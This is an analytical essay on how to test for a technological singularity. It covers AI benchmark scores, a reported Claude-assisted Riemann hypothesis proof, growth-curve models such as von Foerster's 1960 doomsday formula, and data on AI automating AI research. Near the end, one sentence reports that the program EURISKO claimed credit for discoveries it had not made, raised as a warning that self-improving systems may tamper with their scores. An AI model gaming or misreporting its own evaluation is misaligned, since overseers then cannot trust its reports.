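In September, the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Each score used a different harness, the software that passes the puzzle to the model and carries out its moves. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, and 99.9% with a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context.

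The lower figure is the right one for comparing Astra with its rivals. I see no reason to ignore the higher one when asking whether any machine can solve the puzzles, since a model together with its software is also a machine.

AI scores on mathematics tests have risen even faster. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, and the best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Astra had reached 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from slightly different versions of the test, because Epoch had corrected the problems in between and cut the set from 50 to 43.

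Humanity's Last Exam has about 2,500 PhD-level questions across many subjects. No single person could answer them all, so the fair comparison is between a machine and a different expert for each subject. Live Science reports that experts regard reliable success on the exam as necessary for AGI, though it isn't strictly a test of AGI.

A saturated test provides little evidence that a machine surpasses people. If people solve every ARC-AGI-3 puzzle and the scale stops at 100%, a machine can at best tie with them. Errors in a test also distort its scores. Epoch corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems. When the answer key is wrong, a correct solution loses the point, and a machine that gets the point has probably made the same mistake as the key's author.

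Test selection also biases scores against machines, because test writers look for tasks at which current AI fails and drop tests once AI passes them. We can therefore infer from a low score on a new test that some tasks are still hard for AI, but not what share of all tasks they make up.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses a scale with no fixed maximum. Its task time horizon is the length of task an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. But in May 2026, METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that it couldn't reliably measure longer horizons with its tasks.

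*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, is METR's update, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which credits the news site The Information, reports that recent models, including Astra, can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

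An AI with a time horizon of one week fails half the tasks of that length. The horizon also depends on the kind of work tested. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Companies train models by rewarding correct answers. This is easy in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and hard when nobody can quickly judge whether the work is good.

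In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam compared such horizons with figures that Google and OpenAI released on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the AI managed tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure for unclear or impossible requests. Estimates based on METR's tasks were 41 and 33 times as long, or roughly six and nine hours respectively.

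Part of this gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while a specialist in the particular field may be up to ten times faster. That would still leave a factor of three or four unexplained, which Naam attributes to the messiness of real work. This is plausible, but employees choose which jobs to hand to an AI, so their requests aren't a fair sample of all work either.

### The Riemann hypothesis

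On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians consider the most important open problem in their subject. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, extended to complex numbers *s* for which the sum has no finite value. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½. These zeros determine how much the number of primes up to a given size differs from a smooth estimate, so the hypothesis limits how irregularly the primes can be distributed.

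Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude had earlier tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but had improved a related result. Claude raised the proportion of the relevant zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%.

Alpöge released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A day later, the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result, after checking four things:

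- The hypothesis as written in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, is the real Riemann hypothesis.
- Alpöge's code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly Mathlib's version, according to two independent comparison tools.
- Several proof checkers, which different people wrote in different programming languages, accept the proof.

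Lean has had bugs, but a bug in one checker is unlikely to recur in another with separate code, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own check, which included compiling 175,187 Lean modules, according to IlSoftware.it's *Una delle prove matematiche più importanti di sempre passa il controllo*.

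The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved after the Lean community's verdict. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. The listing therefore doesn't point to a known error. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told The New York Times he was "98 or 99 percent certain" that the proof is right, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*.

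The proof is much stronger evidence than a test score. Nobody could have leaked the answer to Claude, because nobody had it, and Claude succeeded where humanity's combined efforts had failed for 167 years. Several independent checkers verified the proof, so its correctness doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic, which had an obvious commercial interest in good news when the proof was announced, a day after its stock market debut.

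Checking the proof doesn't show who found it, however. For that we rely on Alpöge's account, quoted in Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). He says he steered the work towards a promising approach and Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He didn't disclose the version of Claude, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment. The Marcus and Brundage bet counts a great discovery only if it involves little or no human help, and the judges would have to decide whether steering counts as little help. The proof also wouldn't complete the bet's task of turning published proofs into checkable form, which requires success on 20 papers out of 20.

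Proving theorems is also only part of what mathematicians do. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told the Associated Press that he didn't yet understand the result, and that a reader who finishes an ordinary paper should understand deeply why something is true. Someone still has to extract the ideas from more than 250,000 pages of output, which is a separate task from proving the theorem, though machines may turn out to do it too.

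The proof changes one number in the criterion but does not change the result in the worst domain. The ratio of machine to human success on this problem is undefined because human success is zero, and any average that includes this ratio is meaningless.

### The objection from driving

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long argued that success at mathematics and language is weak evidence of general intelligence. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he asked how an adolescent can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice when machines need far more. He has also often said that no household robot can clear a dinner table and load the dishwasher as a ten-year-old can. The neuroscientist Anil Seth similarly told Live Science that AI is very good at coding and proofs but much less good at common-sense reasoning.

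One reply is that driving and housework don't count. Good spoke of intellectual activities, and Hendrycks and colleagues excluded physical skills, as did the two bettors. A machine might surpass humans at all thinking and still be unable to do a plumber's job. This reply is fair against anyone who demands that Good's machine wash dishes, but it narrows "everything" to intellectual activities.

Another reply is that LeCun combines how well a machine performs with how fast it learned, while the criterion, as Good and Vinge worded it, concerns performance. Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers in several American cities, and a passenger has no reason to care whether the car needed 20 hours of practice or 20 million.

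LeCun's point about learning still applies, because learning a new skill quickly is an intellectual activity that doesn't require hands. Of the 10 points for reasoning about new problems, Hendrycks and colleagues give one to adaptation, which they test by having the subject work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback alone. GPT-5 scored zero on it. ARC-AGI-3 tests a similar ability, but Astra's two scores are inconclusive because the model either scores well below people or matches them, depending on the harness.

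### No single ladder

Riemer and Peter (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. They argue that the comparison makes no sense, because "surpass" assumes a single scale of intelligence for humans and machines, and no such scale exists. Human intelligence belongs to a living body that has needs and learns continuously by acting in the world. An AI model has no needs, and its internal settings stay fixed while it runs. It drafts contracts better than nearly all people but fails at things any child can do, so they think there is no answer to which of the two is more intelligent.

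The psychologist Steven Pinker has similarly argued that intelligence isn't a single quantity and that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others. The blogger Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, whatever one's theory of intelligence, and that later models will be more intelligent still and will eventually exceed us.

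His first step is sound, but it isn't enough to establish his conclusion. We can rank the two models without a theory because the newer one is better at nearly everything, so it hardly matters how we weigh the tasks. People and current machines each do better than the other at many tasks, so the result of comparing them depends on the weights. Steady improvement from one model to the next also doesn't guarantee that the machines' weakest ability will ever overtake ours. GPT-5 scored more than twice as high as GPT-4 on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, but both scored zero for storing memories.

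A better reply to Riemer and Peter is that testing whether a machine surpasses humans at "everything" doesn't require a single scale of intelligence. If a machine did better than the best person at every task on the list, it would come out ahead however the tasks were weighted, just as an athlete who wins all ten events wins the decathlon under any scoring system. Riemer and Peter already compare people and machines task by task when they mention contracts and children, and the worst-domain rule requires only such comparisons. Their argument does count against averages and single scores, including any announcement that AI is now "smarter than humans" while it still does better than us at some tasks and worse at others.

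## Growth that becomes infinite or explosive

To apply a growth criterion, one picks a quantity, such as the number of people or the output of the world economy, and measures how fast it grows. This doesn't require comparing minds. The strict version requires growth that would reach infinity at a definite date, while the looser version requires only growth above some very high rate.

### A formula that reaches infinity

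Suppose that a quantity *x* grows according to

d*x*/d*t* = *a*·*x*^(1+*b*).

Dividing both sides by *x* gives the growth rate, *a*·*x*^*b*. If *b* is zero, the rate is always *a*, as in a savings account with fixed interest, and the growth is exponential. If *b* is positive, the interest rate rises with the balance. Integrating the equation from a starting value *x*₀ then gives

*x*(*t*) = *x*₀ / (1 − *a*·*b*·*x*₀^*b*·*t*)^(1/*b*).

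The bracket shrinks over time and reaches zero at *t** = 1/(*a*·*b*·*x*₀^*b*), when *x* becomes infinite, which is called a finite-time singularity. The table uses *x*₀ = 1 and an initial growth rate of 3% a year (*a* = 0.03).

| Year | *b* = 0 | *b* = 0.5 | *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.35 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| 20 | 1.82 | 2.04 | 2.50 |
| 30 | 2.46 | 3.31 | 10 |
| 33 | 2.69 | 3.92 | 100 |
| 60 | 6.05 | 100 | – |
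| 66 | 7.24 | 10,000 | – |
| Infinity | never | year 66.7 | year 33.3 |

With *b* = 1, the first doubling takes 16.7 years, the second 8.3 and the third 4.2. Each takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 33.3 years.

A smaller positive *b* delays infinite growth but doesn't prevent it. With *b* = 0.01, growth still becomes infinite after about 3,333 years. Exponential growth therefore requires *b* to be exactly zero, which no measurement could establish. Some economists have nevertheless argued that knowledge can only grow exponentially. Sandberg quotes a paper that rules out a positive *b* because knowledge can't become infinite in finite time, and a negative *b* because knowledge would then have started from nothing at a definite past date. He objected that a model doesn't have to hold for all time. It can describe several centuries well and stop applying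 before its predictions become impossible.

Growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching infinity on any date. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) gives the case in which the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of the quantity. The solution is *e*^(*e*^(*c*+*kt*)), which soon becomes enormous but always stays finite. A rising growth rate is therefore not by itself evidence of a finite-time singularity.

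### Telling the curves apart

An exponential curve has no special point, since its apparent elbow moves with the scale of the graph. Anil Seth told Live Science in 2026 that from anywhere on such a curve, things look "impossibly steep in front of you and irrelevantly flat behind you". He called it a very bad idea to treat the feeling of being at a critical point as evidence that we are at one, since people would feel that way anywhere on the curve. He thinks we will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight.

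Seth's warning is right for exponential growth, but a curve with positive *b* does have a special date, *t**, and its doubling times shrink as that date approaches. On a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, exponential growth is a straight line, while growth towards a finite-time singularity bends upwards, and Kendiukhov suggests watching for that bend.

However, the bend is slight at first. After ten years, nearly a third of the time it takes to reach infinity, the *b* = 1 column in the table is only 6% above the exponential one. Historical statistics often have larger errors than that.

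### Friday, 13 November 2026

The clearest test of a finite-time singularity so far concerned the growth of the human population. In November 1960, *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", by the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They calculated that the population would approach infinity on that date if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

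Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, multiply until they compete for food, and then their numbers level off. Von Foerster and his students supposed that people differ because they communicate, so a larger population can cooperate better against nature and grow faster. They wrote the growth rate as *a*₀·*N*^(1/*k*), where *N* is the population, which is the equation above with *b* = 1/*k*.

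They fitted the equation to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and obtained

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99.

The exponent makes *b* about 1.01, close to the last column of the table. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. The year 2026.87 falls in mid-November, and Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) points out that the exact day was von Foerster's birthday. The day was a joke, since the margin of error was five and a half years either way.

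The fit looked stable as well as close. The paper claimed that, using the evidence available in their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

The next table compares the formula, evaluated at the start of each year, with rounded estimates of the real population.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Real population (billions) | Growth rate in the formula |
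|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 1.9% |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 2.5% |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 3.0% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 14.4% |

For three decades, the formula's population forecasts were too low. The economist Javier Birchenall, whose essay on the paper appeared in *Science* in October 2026, found that the formula still consistently beat conventional projections, which kept underestimating growth in the 1960s and 1970s. The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) quotes the demographer Harold Dorn, who wrongly predicted in 1962 that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability".

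In an essay reprinted in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), the historian Alan MacEachern dates the failure to around 1993, when the population began to fall behind schedule. The mathematician Brad Willms puts it slightly later, writing in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of schedule in 1994. The table supports Willms, though the difference is well within the errors of a world census.

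The growth rate showed much earlier than the population total that the formula was failing. It peaked in 1963 at over 2% a year and had dropped below 1% by 2020, according to the Ukrainian site bzh.life in *«Кінець світу» 13 листопада 2026 року не настав* (2026). In 1963 the population was growing faster than the formula required, which was only about 1.6%. The required rate kept rising while the actual rate fell, and the two crossed in the 1970s. The total took another twenty years to fall behind the formula because the population had built up a lead. Anyone testing for a finite-time singularity should therefore track the growth rate as well as the total.

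### Why the population curve failed

The paper only partly explained the acceleration. In Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), the demographer Dean Spears said the paper misunderstood where population growth comes from. Better food, sanitation and medicine kept more children alive, but death rates can only fall so far, and once most children survive, families have fewer of them. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen said that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right".

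Michael Kremer's economic model, which Sandberg reviews, shows why the curve fitted and what had to change. Kremer assumed that technology improves in proportion to both the existing technology and the number of people, because more people have more ideas. He also assumed that any extra food goes into raising more people, so everyone stays at subsistence level. Together, these assumptions make the population grow at a rate proportional to its square, d*L*/d*t* = *c*·*L*², which is the growth equation with *b* = 1. Once people became richer and had fewer children, better technology no longer produced more inventors.

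Birchenall accepts the mathematics but thinks von Foerster mistook the conditions of his own time for lasting ones. An observer in 200 BCE who extended the trends of the Neolithic, the age of the first farmers, would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

Demographers also objected that a population can't double in less time than a pregnancy takes. Under the formula, the population doubles in about half the time left until doomsday, when it becomes infinite, so from about May 2025 it would have had to double in less than nine months. Demographers could therefore tell without any data that the formula would fail before doomsday, but not that it would fail as early as it did.

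It is harder to say whether the paper made a false prediction. Its subtitle contained an "if", and the authors urged people to prevent the outcome by roughly halving the birth rate, using a control mechanism they called a "peoplo-stat". According to MacEachern, the birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. Spears thinks it would have fallen even without the coercive policies some governments adopted.

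It is also uncertain how seriously von Foerster meant any of it. He had trained as a magician. MacEachern's *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* reports, from von Foerster's papers, that an early draft had humanity "choke" to death. When *Science* sent him a reply to the article, he wrote a withering rebuttal and then learned that the reply was a joke.

Whatever the intention, the case weakens a common argument for the technological singularity, because the curve had a plausible mechanism, two thousand years of data and some thirty years of successful forecasts, yet its singularity didn't occur.

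### An infinite economy

The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette (2001) fitted similar curves to world population and economic output, and found both compatible with a singularity around 2052, give or take ten years. They didn't expect anything to become infinite. In a passage Sandberg quotes, they called singularities "mathematical idealisations" that foreshadow an abrupt change of regime, like water turning to ice.

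They knew that population growth had already slowed, and took this as a sign that the transition had begun. That reading is possible, but it makes the claim hard to refute, because faster growth can be taken as the approach to a singularity and slower growth as the start of the transition. A critic needs to know which observation would count against the claim.

In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), David Roodman fitted a random model, rather than a smooth curve, to estimates of gross world product, the combined output of all countries, going back to 10,000 BCE. The growth rate in the model depends on the size of the economy and on chance. Starting from the output of 2019, explosion was practically inevitable in the model, with a median date of 2047.

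Roodman called this result implausible, though he didn't think this alone discredits the method. The model also fits the steady growth of recent decades poorly. When he added natural resources that the economy can use up, the infinities disappeared, and an explosion could turn into a collapse. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), an essay for the funder Open Philanthropy, he drew the more modest conclusion that any system whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable.

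If growth follows the equation and explodes in 2047, the growth rate at any point before then is 1/(*b* × years left). In late 2026, with about twenty years left, the world economy should be growing by about 5% a year if *b* = 1 and by about 10% if *b* = 0.5. In October 2025, the International Monetary Fund forecast world growth of 3.2% for 2025 and 3.1% for 2026.

This shortfall doesn't refute Roodman's model, because the explosion comes after 2047 in half of its possible futures, and the model allows for slow decades by chance. The claim that the explosion is "practically inevitable" can be tested only if it comes with a latest date, such as the year by which 95% of the simulated economies have exploded.

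Refitting the smooth formula every year doesn't help, because the predicted date can keep moving later. At 3% growth and *b* = 1, the formula reaches infinity in 33 years. If the economy is still growing by 3% in 2060, infinity will again be 33 years away.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus treated the singularity as a sharp acceleration of economic growth caused by computing. He looked for signs of it other than the growth rate, and asked how far computing can replace the other inputs to production.

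Suppose a factory spends half its budget on computing and half on steel and transport. If computing becomes free but can't replace steel or transport, this infinite improvement at most doubles what the factory can produce for the same money. Growth can explode only if computers and the machines they control also take over steelmaking and transport.

If that were happening, it would show in ordinary statistics. Productivity would grow faster and faster, and a rising share of income would go to the owners of capital, including computers and software, instead of to workers. Nordhaus found no acceleration in productivity. Capital's share of income had risen in the United States, but too slowly to suggest that a singularity was close. Kendiukhov sums up the tests as tending to show that a singularity isn't near, but objects that Nordhaus didn't distinguish accelerating growth from growth that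 reaches infinity in finite time.

Nordhaus's figures predate modern AI, so they can't show what is happening in 2026. The method is still useful because statistical offices publish the numbers regularly and anyone can repeat the tests. But a rising capital share is weaker evidence than rising productivity growth, because it can also come from monopoly profits or weaker trade unions.

### More than 30% a year

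The looser version of the criterion does not require growth to become infinite. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defined explosive growth as gross world product growing by more than 30% a year, and examined whether it could happen by 2100. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had used a similar range, 20–30%, to define transformative AI. Open Philanthropy described that range as roughly ten times the growth rate at the time.

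At 30% a year, the economy doubles in 2.6 years, compared with 23 years at 3%, and is nearly fourteen times as large after a decade. The world economy never grew at close to that rate during the industrial revolution, so the threshold excludes past growth, and it also excludes ordinary fast progress.

The threshold has to apply to the whole world, because a small country can pass 30% after finding oil, as Guyana did in 2022. It should also exclude recoveries. An economy that loses 40% of its output in a war and regains it a year later has grown by 67% without producing more than before. Requiring output to be 30% above its previous peak would exclude such cases.

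The growth of world output has accelerated enormously over the last 10,000 years, but income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for about 150 years. Davidson explains both facts by the loop in Kremer's model. Growth accelerated as long as more output meant more people, and stopped accelerating when that link broke. He takes such growth seriously because AI might restore the loop. An economy can use its output to build more machines that do the work of people. Sandberg likewise concluded that growth could become extremely rapid if minds could be copied.

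Daron Acemoglu reached a very different figure in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that AI would profitably take over about 4.6% of the economy's tasks within ten years and save about 14% of their cost, which together give a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the decade. The economist Tyler Cowen, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in January 2025, expected a larger but still small effect of about half a percentage point of extra growth a year, because institutions and other bottlenecks slow the use of any new technology.

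Much of this disagreement is about how many tasks AI will take over. Acemoglu's multiplication is sound for a few per cent of tasks, but it is of little use for an economy in which machines do nearly all of them. His estimates of what AI can do are also based on studies of early chatbots, and they look low given the test scores of 2026. Cowen's objection doesn't depend on those estimates. If energy, regulation or physical work holds production back, better thinking won't speed it up much, just as free computing couldn't more than double the output of the factory. If he is right, growth will be about 3% a year, but it would also be about 3% in an early stage of Davidson's scenario.

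Explosive growth might stay hidden for years. Suppose AI produces 1% of world output and doubles every year, while the rest of the economy grows by 2%. Total growth is then 3.0% in the first year, 3.9% in the second and 5.7% in the third. It passes 30% only in the seventh year, which begins with AI already making up more than a third of the economy. A jump to 5 or 6% that lasted several years would therefore be worth noticing, although it could have causes other than AI.

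The example assumes that statisticians keep valuing AI's output at the same prices. But when machines make something in abundance, its price tends to fall, and so does its share of the economy. Gross product also omits much of what people mean by progress. A new mathematical theorem, for example, adds almost nothing to it directly. Measured growth could therefore stay below 30% a year even if machines surpassed people at all intellectual work. It might also reach 30% with robots that are still worse than people at some intellectual work, such as philosophy.

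### Weak and strong singularity

Kendiukhov separates these possibilities by defining a weak singularity as machine intelligence exceeding human intelligence, and a strong singularity as machine intelligence approaching infinity in finite time. Sandberg's straight-line model can produce a weak singularity, but a strong one requires something like the growth equation with positive *b*.

His basic model contains both. Machine intelligence, *A*, starts at 1, and human intelligence stays fixed at 100. This ratio is a crude guess based on comparing the calculations per second of the fastest computers of the time with those of the brain. While people do the engineering, *A* grows exponentially, doubling every 18 months in line with processor performance. After about ten years it reaches 100, which is the weak singularity. Machines then take over the work of improving machines, and the equation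 becomes d*A*/d*t* = *k*·*A*². *A* becomes infinite about 2.2 years later, or about twelve years from the start.

If the guess of 100 is too low by a factor of ten, both dates move back by only five years. They depend much more on the assumption that the growth rate rises in proportion to *A*. If it rises only with the logarithm of *A*, the strong singularity never occurs.

Kendiukhov prefers the strong definition because people can't agree on how to measure intelligence or on what level counts. Infinity exceeds every level, so a strong singularity would satisfy everyone. The mathematics partly supports him. In the first table, with *b* = 1, *x* reaches a thousand only twelve days before it reaches a million, so it would hardly matter which of the two was the threshold.

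The usual reply is that no physical quantity becomes infinite. Sandberg notes that even a civilisation spreading in all directions at the speed of light could reach a volume of only 4π*c*³*t*³/3 after a time *t*. Growth that needs material resources can therefore eventually be no faster than the cube of time. Knowledge needs less material, but physics also limits how much information a given region of space can hold. A literal claim that machine intelligence will become infinite on some date is thus testable but almost certainly false.

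Kendiukhov accepts this and uses infinity only to mark a change of regime, but doing so gives up the advantage of his definition. Observers will only ever see a finite value of *A* and a rising growth rate, so people still have to agree on how to measure intelligence and how much of it is enough.

We also can't infer from *t** what the new regime will be. It is only the latest date by which the formula must have stopped applying. The change may come decades earlier and be a slowdown, as it was for population. Von Foerster's formula also fails for the distant past, since it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

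## Machines that speed up their own improvement

In Good's intelligence explosion, progress accelerates because machines take over the work of improving machines. A curve can show the acceleration without showing its cause, so a test needs to establish how much of this work machines have taken over and whether the process could continue without increasing help from people.

### Good's argument, step by step

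Good made his argument in a few lines. Written out in full, it has six steps.

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. (Definition.)
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity. (Mostly a matter of definition, although testing a design also takes chips, factories and time.)
3. People will build an ultraintelligent machine. (Empirical.)
4. That machine can design better machines than people can. Since people designed it, it can design something better than itself. (Follows from steps 1 to 3.)
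5. Its successors can do the same, with gains that stay large and keep coming quickly. (Empirical.)
6. Machine intelligence explodes and leaves ours far behind. (Follows from step 5.)

Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but the first four steps yield only one improvement. Even an endless series of improvements may add up to a limited total. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, gives the example of a system in which each gain is half the size of the one before. If it starts at 100 and first gains 50, it rises to 150, 175 and 187.5, but never reaches 200.

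Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, find the same gap in the argument. In their models, the explosion doesn't follow if new ideas become harder to find too quickly, or if research depends on something that AI can't supply. Whether step 5 holds therefore depends on quantities, such as how quickly ideas become harder to find, that a definition of intelligence can't determine.

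### A process that either runs or doesn't

This criterion looks easier to test than the others because it doesn't require listing every task that people can do or waiting for a quantity to approach infinity. The test is whether machines are improving machines, and AI companies keep detailed records of who wrote which code and which experiments worked.

If the criterion is read loosely, however, it was met long ago. Engineers have used computers to design computers for decades, and smiths used hammers to make better hammers. Cunningham and colleagues point out that almost any technology in human history has contributed to its own improvement. They note that Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by contrast, uses "recursive self-improvement" only for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement.

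Most of the interesting cases lie between these extremes, and three measurements help to tell them apart:

- the share of AI research that AI does;
- how much faster AI progresses because of it;
- whether each gain makes the next one easier or harder to get.

### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that resembles the levels for self-driving cars. At level AL0, AI plays no part. At AL3, it does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, no person is involved. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at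 AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic got these figures. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels, so Anthropic used its own product to judge how much that product contributes. If the same method produced both figures, a constant bias would distort the 26% figure more than the rise from 1%. The share of tasks also doesn't measure their importance, because one good idea for a training method may contribute more than a thousand routine jobs.

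In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had reached its "automated research intern" milestone, which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) succeed at research tasks on their own.

| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
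|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. These figures are consistent with the claim about the intern, because an intern works under direction. They also show how much that direction matters, since agents working alone failed at about two-thirds of the tasks that take a person a working day or slightly less.

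A score on a test of research skills is another kind of measure. 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a Chinese explainer, describes OpenAI's "RSI Index", on which the model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% and its predecessor GPT-5.5 scored 41.7%. The tasks include finding faults in research systems and helping to improve another model. Outsiders can't check the score because OpenAI hasn't published the full set of tasks or their weights. A score of 57.9% also doesn't mean that the model is 57.9% of the way to recursive self-improvement.

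Epoch AI tried a harder test, in which an AI has to invent a training technique. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report that agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time trying to find a technique as good as a recent human one they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. This is an early result based on a single technique. The comparison also favors people, since they published this technique because it worked, and the test excludes their failed attempts from the same month.

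None of these measures shows whether an improved system is better at making improvements. The explainer from 虎嗅网 describes a system called AIDE² that ran unsupervised for eight days and produced seven versions of itself, each better than the last. These versions also did better on unseen tasks, but nobody showed that the later ones were better at making improvements. One could test this by giving the first and seventh versions the same budget and having each improve a third system.

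The evidence from such comparisons is thin. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) finds that some systems have improved how they produce later updates in limited settings, but that existing studies don't establish that self-improvement reliably accelerates. The test must also prevent the system from tampering with its own score. EURISKO, a self-modifying program from the early 1980s, learned to claim credit for discoveries it hadn't made.

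### How much faster progress goes

Even a very large share of automated work may speed up the whole only a little. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists first used for programs that run on several processors. Speeding up half of the work tenfold makes the whole only 1.8 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic met this problem in practice. As Claude wrote more code, the people who had to review it became the bottleneck.

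Estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic depend heavily on what one counts. Between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the lines of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold. In a survey, staff estimated that their own productivity had risen about fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written in April 2026, estimated with low confidence that the effect was about the same as everyone working 1.55 times as fast.

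OpenAI's researchers answered a less direct question in their own survey, which asked how much of their team they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40%. If a team's output is proportional to its size, 60% of the staff with agents produce as much as the whole team without them, which implies a speed-up of about 1.7. The true figure is probably lower, because the last few people on a large team tend to add less than the first few.

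Another approach is to measure the models' progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many test results into one score, and Anthropic keeps a version of it for its own models. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's data, shows that the estimated speed-up depends heavily on when the trend is assumed to have changed. If it changed with the model Opus 4.5, progress became 1.86 times as fast, but if it changed with Opus 4.6, progress became 4.28 times as fast. The higher figure is based on about two months of data.

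A break in the trend also doesn't show what caused it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier 90% acceleration to April 2024, before AI agents did much research. Epoch AI links that acceleration to the rise of models that reason step by step before they answer.

METR has made the most thorough attempt to separate the causes of the acceleration. It spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's confidential research, staff interviews and data on unreleased models, and published its assessment on 5 November 2026. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions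 on its own to the essential stages of training.

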